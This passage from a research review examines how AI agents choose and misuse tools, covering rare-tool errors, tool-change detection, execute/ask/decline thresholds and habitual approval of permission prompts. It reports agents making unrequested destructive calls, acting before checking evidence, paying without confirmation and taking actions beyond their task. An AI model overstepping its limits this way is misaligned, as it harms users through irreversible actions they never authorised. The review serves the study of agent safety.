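Adding correct responses made both models decline more often but call less accurately. With preference training, the smaller model lost less accuracy and the larger one lost none. One likely reason is that half of the preference pairs contrasted a correct call with a faulty one, which also trained the models to make correct calls. The trade-off between over-calling and over-refusing is therefore not fixed. But these tests don't require confirmation before a destructive call, so they can't show whether preference training avoids the drawback that Kovalenko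 and Redchych found.

A more recent version of "change tools" lets the agent search for what it lacks. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) instructs the agent to check the displayed tools first and not to call an unrelated one. If none can advance the task, the agent requests one missing capability by naming the kind of input it has and the kind of output it needs next. A calendar agent without `update_event` could ask for a tool that takes an event's identifier and a new time and returns the changed event. This request describes the operation more precisely than the user's sentence does, so a second search may find a tool that the first missed.

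Switching to another tool is sometimes the best response, as in a test from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) that breaks a tool and provides a designated substitute. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in more than 77% of cases, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 45%. GPT-4o often used a tool that wasn't a substitute, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to retry the broken one.

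## How reliable are agents with rarely used tools?

Agents make most of their calls with a handful of tools and use each of the others rarely. In the coding records that *TraceLab* (2026) analyses, Claude used 54 different tools and OpenAI's Codex used 31, but the top three accounted for over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of Codex's. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that four tools accounted for 92% of Claude Code's calls.

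Usage outside coding is harder to measure. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers. Software and IT tools made up 67% of them, and servers offering mainly such tools had 90% of the downloads. Tools for business, finance and customer service made up 18%, but servers offering mainly those tools had 5% of the downloads. Downloads are a rough guide to usage, because Stein found counts for only a fifth of the servers, and a download doesn't show which of a server's tools an agent calls.

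A tool can be rare in an agent's work, in the model's training data, or in both. Agents may call a hospital's own booking tool thousands of times a day even though no public text mentions it. A command that erases a disk is well documented online, but agents rarely need it.

Training reduces a model's average error over all examples, so functions that are common in the training data influence the model most. Matsuda, Machida and Lo (2026), in *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation*, tried to avoid errors on rare functions by combining three small models and rejecting requests that probably needed such a function. Accuracy on the remaining requests was 83.8%, compared with 46.3% for the best single model on all requests. But the system rejected 80.7% of requests, so it correctly answered only about 16% of all requests.

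### Three reasons for failure

Suppose a dental practice has its own tool, `slot_transfer`, for moving appointments. An agent could fail with it for three reasons:

- The model doesn't know the tool. It may not realize, for example, that `slot_transfer` needs the practice's code for a time slot instead of an ordinary time.
- The model prefers a better-known tool. It calls `update_event`, which changes the calendar but not the practice's own records.
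- The tool has changed. A developer has altered `slot_transfer` so that it also texts the patient, but the description doesn't mention this.

Documentation can help with the first problem. It may not overcome the second, and it causes the third if it is out of date.

Most evidence on the first two comes from models that write code. These models usually call library functions from memory, while an agent with a tool list can read each tool's definition. The results therefore apply most directly to agents that write programs or use a shell.

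### Common and rare cloud functions

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short programs that each stop just before a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. A comment describes what the call should do, and the model has to write the call. The paper measures how common each function is by counting its appearances in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. It classifies functions that appear more than 100 times as common and those that appear at most ten times as rare.

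A call counts as valid if it names the right function and its arguments fit that function's definition. The table gives percentages of all calls. I calculated the last three columns from the published failure shares.

| Model | Common functions: valid | Rare functions: valid | Rare: invented function | Rare: right function misused | Rare: wrong existing function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
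| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.8 | 32.2 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8 | 24.7 | 41.9 | 25.1 | 8.2 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8 | 12.4 | 47.2 | 31.1 | 9.4 |

Only the last column shows misrouting. In one example, CodeGemma called `get_application_health` when the task needed `get_deployed_application_health`. The better models invented far fewer functions than the weaker ones, but they chose the wrong existing function about as often.

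It isn't clear how much rarity contributes to these wrong choices, because the benchmark splits failures by type only for rare functions. GPT-4o's rate of wrong choices was 8.2% for rare functions and at most 6.3% for common ones, where 6.3% was its total failure rate. Granite's total failure rate for common functions was 12.2%, which is higher than its rate of wrong choices for rare functions, so these figures don't show whether it chose wrongly more often when functions were rare.

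Private functions can be even harder to call correctly. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on 200 pieces of code from a Huawei project. On average, 12.75% of calls to public libraries were wrong, compared with 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. These figures include misused functions and wrong arguments as well as invented calls. The models were versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder with at most 13 billion parameters, and newer models have since surpassed them.

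### What documentation repairs and harms

The obvious remedy is to give the model the documentation. In CloudAPIBench, the model first wrote a call, software then searched for documentation on similar functions, and the model tried again using the results. The researchers set the search to find the right document only half the time.

| GPT-4o | Common functions: valid | Rare functions: valid | All functions: valid |
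|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always supplied | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Supplied when the first call looked doubtful | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

When given documentation for the wrong function, the model made mistakes on calls it would otherwise have got right. For a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, the search had to find the right documentation more than 80% of the time before it stopped reducing accuracy on common functions.

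In the last row, a call counted as doubtful if its function didn't exist or if the model gave any part of the name a probability below 0.8. Checking only whether the function exists would miss every misrouted call. With StarCoder2-3B, the existence check alone raised the share of calls to rare functions that were valid from 11.6% to 36.0%, while supplying documentation every time raised it to 46.1%.

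The content of the documentation matters too. When StarCoder2-3B always received the right document, a description alone raised the share of valid calls from 41.8% to 53.2%, while a list of required and optional arguments raised it to 86.8%. This test checks only whether a call fits the definition, so it favours such lists.

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured success by running the finished programs. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 1,670 tasks involving new or changed functions, all of which it had failed three times without help. It passed 43.0% when given the function's name and arguments, 67.2% when given usage examples, and 69.5% when given both. Adding the arguments to the examples helped mainly with functions whose definitions had changed, where success rose from 61.2% to 71.4%.

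Without help, the model chose a wrong function, invented one or avoided the right one in 83.1% of tasks. When it was given the right function's name, it still made one of these errors in 41.9% of tasks. The model also did worse when a search supplied the information, even if the right function was among the five search results.

Larger models had similar difficulties. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, a full specification of every function it needed for tasks with a recent library. Its success rate rose only from 30.0% to 39.0%. In one case, a smaller model's code multiplied an array without first converting it to the library's own format, although the specifications described the functions for both steps.

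An agent can also learn about a tool by trying it out. But models in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) didn't look for inputs that might disprove their guesses about an unfamiliar function. Claude Opus 4 concluded that one function detected capital letters, even though the function had just returned "False" for "ABC". The function actually checked for a capital letter immediately after a lowercase one. Trying out a tool is also undesirable when the calls have real consequences, such as making payments.

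### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

Few published tests cover 2026 models on rare or private tools. In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, renaming tools raised GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate about fivefold. This is close to a test of private tools, since an unfamiliar name is one of their features.

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three popular Python libraries. In one task, the model reads a function's description with the name removed and has to supply the name. The table covers functions that changed, appeared or disappeared between versions.

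| Library | Wrong existing function, GPT-4.1 | Wrong existing function, GPT-5.5 | Invented function, GPT-4.1 | Invented function, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 10.1% | 8.0% | 29.3% | 6.7% |
| NumPy | 19.1% | 11.1% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| SciPy | 15.2% | 8.2% | 18.5% | 3.8% |

From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, the rate of calls to invented functions fell by at least three quarters, but the rate of calls to the wrong existing function fell by less than half. The same happened in a code-completion task with NumPy and SciPy, but with PyTorch both rates fell by about three quarters. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be calls that run without an error message.

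The second reason for failure is a preference for familiar functions. Cipollone and colleagues find that models that don't know the right function tend to fall back on common ones that exist in most versions. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) calls such errors "intent misuse" and gives the example of using an absolute-value function where the code needed the length of a vector.

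The LibEvoBench rates probably overstate the problem for agents. The models couldn't use tools or reason before answering, and the benchmark accepts only one function name, so an equivalent function counts as wrong. On the other hand, these libraries are among the best documented. In a further test on PyTorch, reasoning raised the scores but didn't close the gap between stable and changing functions.

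### When a tool changes

A model can know a tool well and still fail because the tool has changed. *ProbeID* is a method for detecting this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, designed it mainly to catch impostors that copy a trusted tool's description in a public registry, but it can also detect innocent changes. It works in four steps:

1. When a company first approves a tool, software sends it up to 512 test inputs, called probes, and stores the responses.
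2. Before the agent uses the tool later, the software draws a random sample of these probes and sends them to every candidate that might be the approved tool.
3. It removes details that always vary, such as timestamps, and gives each new response a distance from the stored one, between 0 (identical) and 1. It then averages these distances for each candidate.
4. It picks the candidate with the smallest average. If that average is too large, or the runner-up is too close, it picks none.

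The researchers also prove how many probes are enough. Let *γ* be the smallest gap between the right tool's expected distance and that of any wrong candidate, *N* the number of candidates and *δ* the accepted probability of error. The right tool has the smallest average with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of probes *m* satisfies

*m* > (2 / *γ*²) ln(2*N* / *δ*)

With ten candidates, a gap of 0.2 and *δ* = 0.05, this requires 300 probes. A hundred candidates would require only 415, but a gap of 0.05 with ten candidates would require almost 4,800.

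The proof assumes that the right tool is among the candidates, the stored responses are trustworthy, the probes are random, and one probe doesn't affect the response to the next. It also requires *γ* to be greater than zero, which rules out behavioural twins, different tools that give the same responses to all the probes. If the new version of `slot_transfer` texts the patient but returns the same confirmation as before, it is a twin of the old version, and ProbeID will accept it.

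When ProbeID may decline to pick a tool, *δ* limits the probability that a check ends in a wrong pick, not the share of picks that are wrong. If *δ* is 0.05 and ProbeID picks a tool in only 10% of checks, up to half of those picks could be wrong. A correct pick means only that the tool behaves like the approved one, not that it suits the user's request.

In a test with an agent, the researchers replaced some tools with altered versions, and wrong values reached 15 of 16 tasks. With the ProbeID check, wrong values still reached nine tasks, all from two tools whose probes didn't reveal the change. The benchmark reported full task success with and without ProbeID, so its success score didn't reflect the wrong values.

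Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks, and seven of the tools began responding differently although the servers' version numbers were fixed. Three were weather tools whose content had been legitimately updated. Another three returned differently worded error messages after a reinstallation, because a software component they relied on had changed. The last, which recommends Amazon documentation, was giving completely different responses by day 55. None of the changes appeared malicious.

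These results don't show how often changes occur in tools that write or delete data. A probe actually runs the tool, so a company can safely test `delete_event` this way only in a sandbox.

### Why averages hide rare tools

Suppose an agent has 500 tools. Ten of them account for 90% of calls, and the agent gets these calls right 99% of the time. The other 490 share the remaining 10%, with an accuracy of 80%. Overall accuracy is

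0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 97.1%

That is the average over calls. The average over tools counts each tool equally and is much lower:

(10 × 0.99 + 490 × 0.80) / 500 = 80.4%

The first figure shows how often users encounter an error, and the second shows how well the agent handles a typical tool. Of every 1,000 calls, 29 are wrong, and 20 of those are on requests that need a rare tool.

An agent's failure with a single rare tool barely changes either average. If its accuracy with that tool fell from 80% to zero, the average over calls would drop by less than 0.02 percentage points and the average over tools by 0.16 points.

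Both averages also group errors by the tool that the request needed. An agent can call a rare tool when it needed a common one, and common requests are so numerous that even a tiny rate of this error matters. In a million requests, each common tool is the right one 90,000 times and each rare tool about 204 times. Suppose the agent calls `delete_calendar`, a rare tool, for 0.1% of the requests that need `update_event`, a common one. It will then delete 90 calendars by mistake and about 163 on request, so over a third of the deletions will be unwanted, even though its accuracy on `update_event` could still be 99%.

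### How many trials does a rare tool need?

A short test says little about a single tool. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

| Trials without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
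|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If all 490 rare tools had an error rate of 20% and each got 20 trials, about six would pass without an error by luck. Showing that a tool's error rate is below 1% takes 300 trials if there are no errors, and about 470 if there is one.

The trials must use different requests. Wu and colleagues found that models mostly give the same answer to a repeated request, so sending one request 300 times reveals little more than sending it once.

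Real use supplies data on rare tools too slowly. Each rare tool in the example receives about one call in 4,900, so collecting 300 calls to one of them would take almost 1.5 million calls in total. Automatic checks that treat the most common way of using a function as correct don't solve this either. Zhuo and colleagues note that for a rare function, the most common usage isn't necessarily right.

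Testing all 490 tools 300 times each would take 147,000 trials. Pooling similar tools can reduce this number. For example, a company might run ten trials on each of 30 tools that cancel bookings in different systems. If none of the 300 trials produces an error, the group's average error rate is probably below 1%. But any one of the tools could still have an error rate of up to about 26%, because it had only ten trials. Pooling works best when the tools share a design, perform the same operation and have equally distinct names. A tool that is easily confused with another needs to be tested separately.

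The other way is to test destructive tools first, since their errors do the most harm. If 30 of the 490 tools are destructive, 300 trials each comes to 9,000. Some requests should need the destructive tool, and others should need a similar but harmless one. The second group may have to be larger, because showing that the agent calls `delete_calendar` in fewer than 0.1% of requests for `update_event` takes about 3,000 sandboxed trials without a mistaken deletion.

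## When should an agent execute, ask or decline?

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes be unsure whether a call is right. It can execute the call, ask the user or do nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the call is to be right, how much harm a wrong one would do, and how much trouble a question would cause.

### The execution threshold

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, derive a rule for choosing between executing a call and making none. Let a right call be worth 1, no call 0 and a wrong call −*L*, and let *p* be the probability that the call is right. On average, executing is worth

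*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is greater than zero, the value of making no call, when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

| Loss from a wrong call, *L* | Confidence needed | Value of executing at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 99 | 99% | −4.00 |

An agent that is 95% sure a call is right should therefore make it if a wrong call would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good, but not if it would do 99 times as much. In the dentist example, `delete_event` needs a higher confidence threshold than `update_event`.

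The rule assumes that the confidence is calibrated. If only 85% of the calls made at "95% confidence" are right, executing with *L* = 9 loses 0.5 on average instead of gaining 0.5.

It also uses the same loss for every wrong call, but Subramani and colleagues note that the harm can depend on which call would have been correct.

Finally, the rule doesn't account for the harm of doing nothing when a request is urgent. If doing nothing causes a loss of *m*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *m*) / (1 + *L*). With *L* = 9 and *m* = 4, for example, an agent should execute when its confidence is above 50%, instead of 90%.

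### Adding the option to ask

The rule can be extended to include asking. Suppose a question costs the user *c* in time and patience, and the answer always enables the agent to make the right call. Asking is then worth 1 − *c*, and it beats executing when

*c* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*)

At 95% confidence, the limit on *c* is 0.5 for *L* = 9 and 5 for *L* = 99. Asking is also better than doing nothing only if *c* is below 1, so if *L* is 99 and *c* is 2, the agent should do nothing. For a call with *L* = 1/9, the limit is only about 0.06, so the agent should usually act without asking.

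If the penalty *c* for asking a question is less than 1, the agent should execute only when *p* is at least 1 − *c* / (1 + *L*), a threshold that rises as *c* falls. With *L* = 9 and *c* = 0.1, the threshold is 99%, compared with 90% when the agent can't ask.

The weakest assumption is that the user's answer always resolves the uncertainty, because users can misread a question or not know the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general rule, which it traces to research on "learning to defer". Under this rule, the agent hands a decision to someone else when its own expected loss exceeds that person's expected loss plus the added loss from asking.

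The value of asking also depends on the question. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Deng and colleagues that picks the question with the largest expected information gain,

*H*(*θ*) − E[*H*(*θ* | answer)]

where *θ* is what the user wants, *H* measures the agent's uncertainty about it in bits, and E is the average over possible answers. If the user has two dentist appointments tomorrow and is equally likely to mean either, the uncertainty is one bit. "The one at 10 or the one at 2?" removes all of it, while "Do you want it at 4 PM?" removes none.

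### Estimating confidence from the model's layers

To use these rules, an agent needs an estimate of *p*. The simplest is the raw token probability, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token of the call. It is often badly calibrated. Subramani and colleagues' method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimation), also uses the model's intermediate layers:

1. The model writes its call as usual.
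2. At each position in the call, software takes the hidden state of every earlier layer and finds the token it would produce if that layer were the last. This gives one rough draft of the call per layer.
3. A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call.
4. A small classifier converts these similarities and the raw token probability into a probability that the call is right. It learns to do this from 1,500 calls already labelled right or wrong.

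For a request about rain in Sydney, the early layers of Llama 3 8B produced gibberish. Layer 25 produced fragments such as "weather" and "Sydney", and only the last of the 32 layers gave the tool's name, `forecast_weather`.

MICE is based on the idea that a call that takes shape gradually deserves more trust than one that changes abruptly in the last few layers. This would fit Chen's finding that wrong choices may arise late in the model's computation, but the MICE classifiers provide little direct support for the idea. Their most important input was raw token probability, and the importance of the individual layers followed no clear pattern.

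Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on 750 requests involving 50 tools. The table shows the average value per request when the agent executes only above the threshold. An agent that never makes a call scores 0.

| Model | Confidence estimate | Low risk (*L* = 1/9) | Medium risk (*L* = 1) | High risk (*L* = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Raw token probability | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
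| Llama 3 8B | MICE | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw token probability | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MICE | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Raw token probability | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MICE | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

When the risk is low, the agent's confidence estimate hardly matters because executing almost every call is close to the best policy. An agent that uses raw token probability to decide when to act does worse at high risk than one that never acts.

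MICE avoids that loss mainly by making very few calls. A score of 0.024 is equivalent to 18 right calls and no wrong ones in 750 requests. A simpler method, which looks up how often past calls with a similar raw probability were right, scored exactly 0 at high risk with all three models. So most of the improvement comes from calibration, and the intermediate layers add a little.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 70% of calls are right, an estimator that gives every call a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right calls from wrong ones.

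MICE did worse on tools that were missing from its training data. On these tools, the version in the table scored slightly below zero at high risk with all three models, so it may be least reliable for new tools. It also needs the model's hidden states, so outsiders can't use it with closed models. The three models are small and date from 2024, and the low-risk scores suggest that Llama 3 8B made the correct tool call only about 42% of the time. MICE might perform quite differently on a current model that is usually right.

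### Do models act on their stated confidence?

With a closed model, a user can ask how confident it is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. They offered models one point for a right answer to an exam question and nothing for declining, and set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The threshold is the same as for tool calls, so at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

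The models kept answering almost every question, however high the penalty. An explicit instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then had software apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. At penalties of 10 or more, the average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087 for GPT-5 mini and from −0.517 to −0.169 for Gemini 3 Flash.

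But all ten scores were still negative, so every model would have done better by declining every question. The models' stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. Enforcing the threshold from outside the model helps, but it can't make up for an inaccurate confidence estimate.

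Those results come from exam questions rather than tool calls, and the penalty was only a number in the prompt. A plain instruction may work better with agents. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* reports that, in a test with simulated tools, explicitly telling 12 models to quit when they lacked confidence raised their average safety score by 0.39 on a 0-to-3 scale, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

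Confidence is harder to interpret in a task with many calls, even if the confidence in each call is perfectly calibrated. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of ten calls right, the share of runs without errors can be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one error, to 95%, if the errors always occur together.

Lin and colleagues measured agents' stated confidence in runs of up to 50 steps with four models. It did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs.

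They add that a high risk of failure isn't in itself a reason to ask. If two runs are equally likely to fail, a question might still save one but come too late for the other, which has already deleted a file. Asking is most useful before an irreversible call, and even an accurate warning is of little use after it.

### Looking before acting

The formulas treat *p* as fixed, but an agent can often raise it by reading more data. For example, it can check that a charge really is a duplicate before refunding it. A lookup like this requires nothing of the user except a short wait.

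In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), Lin, Cao and colleagues used SafeActBench, a set of 656 tasks, to test how well agents make this decision. In one part, the model only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. In another, the agent must gather the evidence itself and then take one action. They ran five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two agent programs.

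The models judged proposed actions correctly 78% to 98% of the time. But when they had to gather the evidence themselves, they acted before it was complete in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of proposals correctly but acted too early in 38.8% of such runs. When it waited for the evidence, it always completed the action correctly.

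These rates count an early action as a failure even if it turns out to be right, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm. Still, an agent that acts before checking depends on luck to get the action right.

In another experiment on 43 tasks, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable. Three agents still acted about half the time. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

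Oddly, the agents became more cautious when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 6 of the 43 tasks with this claim, compared with 23 without it. Perhaps the claim drew attention to a gap that the agent would otherwise have ignored.

### Confidence or known effects?

Software can check what kind of effect a call would have instead of estimating whether the call is right. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a system designed to make agents faster. While the model is still writing its call, software drafts a likely one from the user's past calls. It can run the draft immediately so that the result is ready if the model writes the same call. If the model writes a different call, the software discards the result. That wastes only some computing if the draft was a search,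 but it doesn't undo a payment.

The simulations used streams of 400 calls to 21 tools, 14 of which had irreversible effects such as moving money or deleting data. Each drafted call repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant a different object. Each irreversible tool had a severity from 1 to 10, and the total harm is the sum of the severities of the wrong irreversible calls.

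| Rule for running a draft early | Cost | Wrong irreversible calls | Harmless early runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every draft | 800 | 124 | 255 |
| Run irreversible drafts only above a confidence threshold | 255 | 40 | 244 |
| Never run irreversible drafts early | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows from the rule itself, because software that never runs an irreversible tool early can't wrongly run one early, however bad the drafts are. The rule slows the agent down, since about 41 correct irreversible calls per stream had to wait until the model confirmed them. The 214 early runs of safe tools went ahead as before.

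The confidence gate failed because a draft can closely resemble the current request and still be wrong. In a separate test on BFCL requests, wrong drafts had similarity scores as high as 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 let through 33% to 60% of them.

However, "confidence" here means how similar the new request is to an old one, not a calibrated probability. The simulation was also a hard test, because three quarters of the irreversible drafts were wrong. It therefore doesn't show that a well-calibrated estimate would fail as badly.

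The gate also does not prevent misrouting. It waits until the model has confirmed the call, but the model may have chosen `delete_event` when the user wanted `update_event`. The gate also relies on developers to declare each tool's effects correctly. If a developer labels a payment tool as safe, the software will run it early.

The simulation nevertheless shows that knowing the effect is enough, without estimating *p*, when a brief wait for the model always settles whether the draft matches the model's call. When only the user can settle the matter, the wait is longer and each question burdens the user.

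### Clarifying questions and requests for permission

An agent can ask the user two kinds of question. A clarifying question asks for information the agent lacks, such as which of two appointments to move. A request for permission asks the user to approve an action the agent is ready to take, as in "Shall I delete the 2 PM appointment?"

If the user refuses permission for a call, the agent learns that the call is wrong but not which call would be right. If the agent then does nothing, asking for permission is worth *p* − *c*, compared with 1 − *c* for a clarifying question that identifies the right call. The difference is 0.05 when the agent is 95% confident and 0.5 when it is 50% confident, so a very unsure agent should ask what the user wants instead of proposing its best guess.

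BFCL's standard test can't reward an agent for asking for confirmation or clarification, because its scripted user never answers. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore added a user that does. When the agent proposes a destructive action, this user says yes if the reference solution contains that action at that point, and no otherwise. If the agent asks a clarifying question, the user repeats the original request once.

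Claude Haiku 5.5 benefited most, and its average accuracy rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. The improvement came mainly from the 101 conversations in which the user answered at least once. Haiku passed 29 of these, compared with 11 of the same conversations in the standard test.

The other models gained little or nothing. The two xLAM models hardly ever asked. An agent benefits from asking only if it uses the answer, and Qwen3-8B often didn't. It received 122 answers without improving, and it made the approved call only 11 of the 38 times the user told it to go ahead.

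Haiku's improvement came from clarifying questions. Of the 800 conversations, 712 require at least one destructive call. Haiku completed 6 of these with every destructive call confirmed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and the other models completed none, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted only 178 of the 712. In Haiku's case, 3.8% of destructive calls followed a "yes" from the user.

Many BFCL requests are explicit, so the models didn't need to ask for permission every time. If an agent is 99.9% sure and *L* is 9, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.009, which hardly justifies interrupting the user.

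More worryingly, Haiku also made destructive calls that nobody requested. It made 201 of these collateral calls in the standard test and the same number when the user could answer questions. Being able to ask didn't lead it to ask before these calls, where a question would have helped most.

The scripted user is also a weak safeguard against some errors because it approves the right function even if the agent proposes to use it on the wrong file or send the message to the wrong person.

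### Does trained confirmation carry over to new tools?

Training can teach a model to ask for permission, at least with familiar tools. In their earlier study, Kovalenko and Redchych instructed models to confirm before any irreversible action. Qwen3-4B still made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, but it made none after training on similar tasks.

The habit didn't carry over well to the simulated shop, whose tools weren't in the training data. The table covers 547 shopping tasks, with the same instruction to confirm.

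| Model | Tasks solved, untrained | Tasks solved, trained | Unconfirmed destructive calls, untrained | Unconfirmed destructive calls, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 82.6% | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.6% | 53.6% | 1 | 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.9% | 39.7% | 2 | 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 8.2% | 35.4% | 2 | 39 |

The three weaker models may have made few unconfirmed calls before training because they rarely got far enough to buy or cancel anything. That can't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the tasks before training. Its success on purchases fell from 75% to 32% after training, largely because it paid without asking.

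Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the models learned to confirm tool calls based on the tool's name rather than its effect. To weaken the link with names, they wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the office training examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop then fell from 24 to 19, a drop small enough to be chance, and success on purchases rose to 50%.

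Preference training reduced unconfirmed calls to 5, but the share of shopping tasks solved fell to 67.1%. Some of the models trained to decline when a tool was missing also became more careful but less useful.

All four models have at most four billion parameters, and a larger one might learn the general rule. Until someone shows that it does, a company can't assume that an agent that reliably asks for confirmation before using its old tools will also ask before using a new one. Software outside the model can require confirmation for every tool labeled destructive, whatever its name.

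### Approval by habit

A request for permission helps only if the user reads it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes older research on similar prompts, which found that few people paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. An agent's request may also leave out the information needed to judge the action. For example, a user who reads "Delete event 4417?" can't tell from the question which appointment that is.

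*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever is in that script. Like other collections of incidents, these reports don't show how often such problems occur.

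A controlled study gives more direct evidence that users approve actions they could have blocked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules for when their agent could act alone and had to ask. Under these rules, the agent took 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them. This doesn't prove that they approved out of habit, since some may have considered the actions acceptable.

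*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it can also come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users automatically approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they don't necessarily stop supervising.

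Habitual approval changes the value of asking. If the user approves a wrong call with probability *a* and never refuses a right one, asking for permission is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*)*aL* − *c*

With *p* = 0.95, *L* = 99 and no penalty for asking, the expected value of asking is 0.95 if the user catches every wrong call. If the user approves nine in ten wrong calls, it falls to about −3.5, only slightly better than the −4 from executing without asking. The user has to catch more than about 81% of wrong calls for asking to be better than doing nothing.

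Frequent questions also make later ones less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a guard that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is likely to approve without reading. The harm from a question therefore includes the errors the user will later miss because of it. If an agent asks before every harmless calendar change, its user may be less likely to notice when it proposes to delete the calendar.

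## What reduces wrong calls and limits their damage?

A user who has to approve every change soon stops reading the requests, so other safeguards need to catch most wrong calls first. Developers can make tools easier to tell apart, hide tools the current step doesn't need, check or restrict calls before they run, and make the calls' effects reversible.

### Clearer descriptions

The simplest improvement is to remove duplicate tools. If a catalog has two tools that send a Gmail message, a developer can drop one and lose nothing. Merging tools with different effects doesn't help, because the agent can choose the wrong value for an `action` argument instead.

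Companies often can't merge tools at all, since other software depends on them. Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *JTPRO*, therefore keep every tool and its name, and rewrite only the text that the model reads. Their method repeats four steps:

1. An agent attempts a small batch of requests for which the right call is known.
2. A second model reads the errors and proposes changes to the agent's general instructions and to the descriptions of the tools involved.
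3. Software merges these changes with the best version so far and reruns the batch.
4. If the score improves, the software tests the new version on separate requests and keeps it if it does at least as well as the best earlier one.

In one catalog, for example, the tools `search` and `web_search` had overlapping descriptions. Under the new description of `search`, agents should use it for searches limited by country, language or date, and use `web_search` for general queries.

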